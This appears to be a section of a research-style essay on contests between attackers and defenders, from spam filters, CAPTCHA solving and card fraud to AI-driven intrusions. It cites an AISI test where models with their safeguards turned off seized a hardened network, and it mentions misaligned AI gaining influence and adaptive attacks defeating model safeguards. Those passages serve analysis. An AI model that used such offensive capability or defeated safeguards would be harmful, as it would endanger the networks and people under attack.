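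The 2023 study also found that solving services charged more to pass reCAPTCHA v3 when the worker had a higher trust score from Google. The services were therefore already charging for workers' reputation as well as their labour.

Some attackers have begun to do without solving services. *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (2026) describes a forum discussion in which someone asked whether human solvers were still necessary. The questioner was already using AI to speed up some jobs, but still found it most convenient to pay a person for many of them. Another user reported creating GitHub accounts in bulk without a solving service, by giving the audio CAPTCHAs to Google's general-purpose model, Gemini. These are unverified reports from two people.

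### How much machine learning did attackers use?

For most of this history, the defenders had machine learning and the attackers mainly had scripts and cheap labour. Storm's owners distributed message templates and lists of links, and infected computers combined them. Many spammers didn't remove dead addresses from their lists, because sending was so cheap that doing so was hardly worth the trouble. On some days before McColo went offline, Clayton's provider rejected 900,000 messages to addresses that didn't exist, compared with about 50,000 a day afterwards.

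People also did much of the adapting. Spammers found the holes in Zdziarski's parsers by trial and error, and drug sellers manually blocked buyers they suspected. *Dirty Jobs*, by Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues, used over seven years of data from Freelancer.com to study the market for hired labour in online abuse. Creating accounts was one of the main kinds of work. Spam sellers did use some of the defenders' methods, such as commercial fraud-scoring software to screen out stolen cards, but they did so to protect their income, not to get past filters.

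People use the term "AI attack" for three different things. An attacker can automate a fixed procedure, as Storm did. An attacker can also use a trained model as a tool, for example to read a CAPTCHA or write a phishing email. In the third case, the attacking program learns from the defender's decisions and changes its behaviour, like the simulated fraudster in *FRAUD-RLA*. The theorems on cycling assume that two learning programs face each other, which happens only in this third case.

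| Contest | Main methods before about 2020 | Trained models as tools | Programs that learn from the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Templates, botnets, manual testing | Common by 2025 for writing phishing emails, by an industry estimate | Shown in experiments, not in these field studies |
| CAPTCHAs | Hired workers and some solving software | On sale by 2023, widespread by 2026 | Shown in experiments, not in these field studies |
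| Payments | Stolen cards, probing, deceiving victims | Reported by vendors, but not counted in official loss statistics | Shown in simulations only |
| Advertising | Scripted bots, some tuned to pass a given detector | Unclear | Unclear |

Attackers may hide their best methods, and a bank can't easily tell whether a person or a program chose the amount of a fraudulent payment. But attackers also had little reason to build learning systems when they could rent what they needed. Ousat and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the security company Kasada on 22 groups that try out stolen passwords. In 65% of the attacks, the groups used CAPTCHA-solving services and connections routed through home internet addresses, although 85% of their targets had bot detection.

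In some of these contests, attackers and defenders now have roughly equal access to models. This happened first with picture CAPTCHAs, where by 2021 an attacker could run a solver about as accurate as hired workers. Phishers have been able to use capable language models since about 2023. But defenders still have more data and feedback. An email provider sees the mail of millions of users, and a bank sees every payment its customers make, while a spammer or thief learns only from their own attempts.

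The long-running data on spam filters and card losses therefore mostly show machine-learning detectors facing people with scripts, stolen data and hired help. The record of both sides using machine learning covers at most the last few years, and even in that period no field study has yet documented an attacker's program and a defender's program learning from each other over many rounds.

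## Do these results carry over to equally capable AI attackers and defenders?

No one has yet documented a long contest between an AI attacker and an AI defender of equal ability. Forecasts about such contests rest on general arguments, a few months of evidence from computer security, and analogies with older contests such as spam filtering. These analogies work fairly well for ordinary cybercrime but badly for attacks that need to succeed only once.

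### Why defenders might gain more from AI

Security researchers have long thought that attackers have the advantage on the internet. Schneier (2018) argued in *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance* that AI could overturn this. Attackers can leave much of their work to computers, but defenders depend on people to interpret alarms and act on them. People can't match the speed and scale of computers, though they are better at recognising false alarms and responding to something new. Defenders therefore have more to gain if AI takes over that work. Cybersecurity Dive (2021) reported that Schneier also expected programs that find software flaws to help hackers, but said software companies could run the same programs first and patch the flaws they find.

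Narayanan and Kapoor (*AI as Normal Technology*, 2025) add that defenders can guard against attacks after a model has produced its output. A model writing a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is a marketer or a phisher, so restricting the model does little. But a phishing email still has to get past email filters, browser warnings and operating system protections. Engineers developed these against human attackers and can strengthen them.

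The email record supports this for bulk phishing, since commercial filters missed a smaller share of it in 2026 than before ChatGPT. Providers' wider view of the traffic also helps. However, downstream checks are much less effective against payment scams.

*Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that defenders can gain more from AI than attackers because they can delay and obstruct intruders. But this requires AI that performs defensive tasks reliably, and defenders who keep up with the faster discovery of flaws. CSET considers the advantage "far from guaranteed".

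Dave Chismon, an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), doubts that defenders can yet use the same tools as freely. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises his reasoning. An attacker's program gets a clear signal when a break-in works, but a defender's program often gets no clear signal of whether it has succeeded. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, while a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business it was supposed to protect. A person therefore has to approve each action, which brings back the bottleneck that Schneier hoped AI would remove.

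If Chismon is right, an attacker and a defender with the same model would still react at different speeds. In the earlier two-tactic game, slower retraining alone raised the defender's leak rate from 4.9% to 36.1%.

Spam filters and fraud scores avoided this problem. They act on millions of events without human approval, because one wrongly blocked payment does little harm and the bank can reverse it. An action's impact and reversibility are also among the factors in the NCSC's framework for automating defence. How far the hopeful argument extends may therefore depend on how many defensive actions engineers can make low-impact and reversible.

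### Investment that helps attackers first and defenders later

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens when both sides invest more. They used contest success functions, which give the attacker's chance of winning for each combination of investments. In their simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered flaws, growing investment favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

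The mechanism is saturation. An attacker needs a flaw that the defender hasn't already found and fixed. When both sides have searched only a little, the attacker can search more and find new flaws, few of which the defender has found. After both have searched a great deal, the defender has fixed nearly everything the attacker finds.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds the same share q of them. On average, the attacker finds 100 × q × (1 − q) flaws that the defender misses.

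| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker has found | Chance that there is at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

The average number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses starts to fall once each side finds half of all flaws. But an attacker who needs only one such flaw is almost certain to have it until both sides find well over 90%.

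Equally capable AI might improve the defender's odds. If both sides use the same model, they will probably find many of the same flaws, so a software company that searches its code before release could fix most of the flaws an attacker would later find.

The table also assumes that the defender fixes every flaw it finds. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence, and many organisations lag behind. A hospital that installs patches a year late gains little from the software company's thorough search, and the patches can show attackers where to look. Schneier, in an interview published by Google Cloud, blames incentives. Society bears much of the cost of a breach, so a company can save money by neglecting security.

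The question of whether AI favours attackers or defenders is ambiguous. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several things the "balance" can mean, including the incentive to attack, the extent of the damage and the difficulty of attacking. These measures can move in opposite directions, as the average loss and the number of cases did in British card fraud.

### Can the defender copy the attacker's strategy?

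The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a broader symmetry argument in *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019), which concerns AI systems that pursue goals their makers didn't intend. The assumption is that for any strategy such a system could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains about as much. If people with trustworthy AI started with 99% of the world's resources, they should end up with about 99% of the influence. Christiano also discussed ways the assumption might fail.

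The argument implies that ability alone doesn't favour the side with bad intentions when opponents are equally capable. But it concerns competition for influence, which both sides want more of. A defender protecting a particular target wants something different from the attacker and often has no use for the attacker's strategy. For example, an email provider can't keep inboxes clean by sending spam. (Scambaiting is an exception, because the defender copies the scammer's method of posing as someone else.) The attacker's goal can also be simpler, as when someone wants to destroy a power station that its operator has to keep running every day.

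### Two results from late 2026

On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The attackers use frameworks that let a language model carry out an intrusion (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Security testers originally used such frameworks to look for weaknesses in systems with the owners' permission. Attackers now combine them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. They reportedly used one framework, Artex, in an intrusion at the European Commission in October.

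These frameworks search exhaustively and adjust immediately after a failure, but the NCSC had seen them exploit only familiar weaknesses. It concluded that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks are also noisy and so easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later ones might not be. Its conclusion about prevention can cover only the attacks that someone noticed. If attackers already have stealthier tools, it will leave out some of their attacks, just as measured rates of advertising fraud leave out convincing bots.

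There is also evidence that defenders are using AI to fix flaws first, as Schneier suggested. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the developers of Linux, the open-source operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month. In early November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

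A week after the NCSC's finding, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a result that looks much worse for defenders. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to take administrative control of the Windows computers in the company's research division.

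| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | not applicable | not applicable |

In *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the network. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models invented techniques, tested them and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in earlier tests.

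AISI's test network had automated protection on its computers but no security team, and neither people nor AI responded to the intrusion. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists this among several limitations. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' stronger protections, and a router error let the models reach internal services more easily than intended. On the other hand, the network had none of the outdated systems that make many real networks easier to attack, and more money or human guidance might have improved the models' results.

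Like the simulated card fraudster in *FRAUD-RLA*, the models faced a defence that couldn't respond. Whether this matters depends on how quickly a real team would notice the intruder. A team that detected it at the start and took four hours to shut it out would have stopped even the fastest run, but a team that checked its alarms the next morning might have been too late. A closer test of equally capable attackers and defenders would give both sides the same model, let them adapt over many rounds, and count how often the defender disrupted legitimate work.

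The two findings concern different attackers. The NCSC described people using tools that were already in circulation, while AISI tested some of the strongest available models without their safeguards. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trailed the best models in cyber tests by 6 to 10 months. It later found smaller gaps. If the gap stays below 10 months, criminals could have models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by autumn 2027. However, AISI cautions that open-weight models may not reproduce the latest jumps in ability.

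The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts that AI will benefit attackers in the short term and defenders in the long term, partly because it helps with detection. The evidence from 2026 is consistent with that forecast but covers too short a period to test the prediction about defenders.

### Five conditions behind the older results

The older contests had five features that helped to keep losses bounded. The table gives a judgement of how far each would hold elsewhere.

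| Feature | Contests that depended on it | Cybercrime | Conflict between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many cheap attempts, with quick feedback for the defender | Email most, cards less | Partly | Not for the rarest and worst attacks |
| Tolerable single losses | All of them | Usually | Often not |
| A channel that the defender controls | Email, cards, bot checks | Partly | Rarely |
| Attackers limited by profit and law | Spam and advertising fraud most | Mostly | Hardly |
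| Slow change in what attackers can do | Email and cards | No longer | No longer |

Email filters recover quickly because users report new spam within hours. In British payments, losses have grown fastest from scams, which victims can take years to report. Intrusion tools that are easy to detect should give companies plenty of examples to learn from, as bulk spam does. But a state preparing to disable an enemy's power grid could practise on copies of the equipment and then attack once, leaving the defender no earlier attempts to study.

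In nearly all the older contests, a single loss did little damage. A ransomware attack can do far more, but most companies survive one. A government can't accept losing control of its weapons as a routine loss.

Defenders could change the rules because they controlled the channel. Mailbox providers can refuse any message, and card networks could introduce chips and cut off spammers' banks. Companies control their own networks, so they can use CSET's delays and frictions, but they depend on software that others wrote. No state has a gateway where it can inspect everything another state sends. The problem is worse for biological attacks, because no filter stands between a pathogen and the people it infects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

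Spammers stop when sending is no longer profitable, so a filter can defeat them without blocking every message. Ransomware gangs also need to make money, and banks and police can obstruct them in similar ways. A state-sponsored group doesn't depend on profit, so defenders can't stop it by making its attacks unprofitable. It is also less likely to move to other targets, because a spy who wants one ministry's files has to keep attacking that ministry. States do fear retaliation, which has no close parallel in spam and may keep the worst attacks rare even where defences are weak. Because that restraint is political, the rarity of such attacks wouldn't show that the defences work.

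Slow change gave defenders time to retrain their models. Image spam took about two years to peak, and few attackers seem to have used machine learning until recently. Picture CAPTCHAs, by contrast, failed permanently once programs could solve them. In cyberattacks, the best models first completed an attack on AISI's small, weakly defended network in April 2026 and broke into the hardened one in November. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the hardened network to hold "for a lot longer".

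### When one success is enough

Tolerable losses are the condition that matters most. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Bitdefender's spam filter let through 0.018% of spam in June 2026, among the best results in the independent tests. At that rate, a spammer has a 1% chance of getting at least one message through in 56 attempts, a 50% chance in about 3,850, and a 90% chance in about 12,800. Sending 3,850 messages would cost 31 cents at the $80 per million that botnet owners charged when the Storm botnet was active. A spam message that gets through is probably an advertisement for pills that the recipient deletes, but the same leak rate would be disastrous if a single success could start an epidemic or disable a country's power supply.

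To keep the chance of any success in a million attempts down to 1%, the defence could let through only about one attempt in 100 million, a rate roughly 18,000 times lower than the filter's. Testers would also struggle to confirm such a rate, because even with no failures they would need about 300 million independent trials to be 95% confident that the true rate was that low. The June 2026 spam test used fewer than 100,000 spams.

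Defenders against catastrophic attacks therefore have to limit the number of attempts as well as the leak rate. If each attempt cost $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra in AISI's test, 3,850 attempts would cost about $650,000, which would deter most criminals with modest targets but not a state.

Defenders can also make an attack pass through several stages. In the Google Cloud interview, Schneier recommends thinking about an intrusion as a "kill chain" of seven steps, each of which gives the defender a chance to intervene. If the defender has an independent 50% chance of stopping an intruder at each step, only 0.8% of intruders get through. This reverses the usual asymmetry between attacker and defender, because the defender can stop the intruder by succeeding at any one of the seven steps.

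### Failures that come together

The figure of 0.8% assumes that the seven steps fail independently. If the same AI model guards all of them, an attack that gets past it at the first step may get past it at the rest. In the extreme case, the later steps stop no one else and half of the intruders get through. Researchers who attack the safeguards of AI models have also often found that defences that stop known attacks fail against attackers who adapt to them.

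The email tests suggest that spam that gets past one company's filter is probably harder than average for other companies' filters to catch. The two add-ons missed 0.9% and 8.3% of the 108 spam messages that got past Microsoft's basic filter, while leading filters in the main VBSpam round missed well under 0.1% of all spam. The sample is small, and the products in the two comparisons may differ. Each add-on still caught most of the spam that Microsoft's filter missed, but less than multiplying the two filters' overall miss rates would predict.

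Correlation between attempts can help the defender. If a filter always makes the same decision about the same message, sending that message 3,850 times is no better than sending it once. The attacker needs different attempts, and a capable AI could produce many and choose among them better than at random. Suppose exactly one of 5,556 possible methods works, which gives each a 0.018% chance. An attacker who picks at random, sometimes repeating failed methods, needs 3,850 attempts for an even chance of success. One who never repeats a failed method needs only 2,778, and is certain to succeed by the end of the list. An attacker who also learns from each failure which other methods to skip would need fewer still.

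Shared weaknesses among targets can make successful attacks rarer but more widespread. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 power companies, each has a 0.1% chance of being successfully attacked in a given year. If their failures are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one fails, but only about one chance in nine million that ten or more do. If they all rely on the same flawed defence, the chance of any failure drops to 0.1%, but all 1,000 would fail together.

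The average number of failures is one in both cases. Shared defences are therefore safer if a single failure would be a catastrophe, and much more dangerous if a country can cope with a few failures but not with hundreds at once. Spam filtering offers little evidence of this danger, because mailbox providers used different filters and a failure at one of them did no lasting harm.

### Attackers and defenders far more able than people

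The balance between attackers and defenders can shift even if both improve equally. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) considers what happens when a field approaches a performance ceiling, beyond which better AI adds little. The defender can then no longer rely on having a better model, so the outcome depends on whether the task favours attack or defence. The paper gives the example that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

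Software may be more favourable to defenders. A program has a limited number of flaws, and a capable enough defender could find nearly all of them before release. That would put software in the bottom row of the earlier table. But developers keep introducing flaws as they add code, and old code stays in use for years.

Defences that rely on something the attacker has to obtain, such as the secret key in a payment card, should survive better than tests of ability, but they still depend on the security of the system around the secret. In AISI's test, the models had to obtain the stored form of an administrator's password, and they did so by attacking the services around it.

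They might also ask a person for it, as fraudsters already do with passcodes, and a system far better than people at persuasion would presumably succeed more often. Software companies can't fix this weakness with a patch. An equally capable AI adviser could warn the customer before a payment, but the customer might ignore it, as many scam victims ignore their bank's warnings. To be more effective, the adviser might need the power to delay or refuse payments, but its false positives would then hold up or block customers' legitimate payments.
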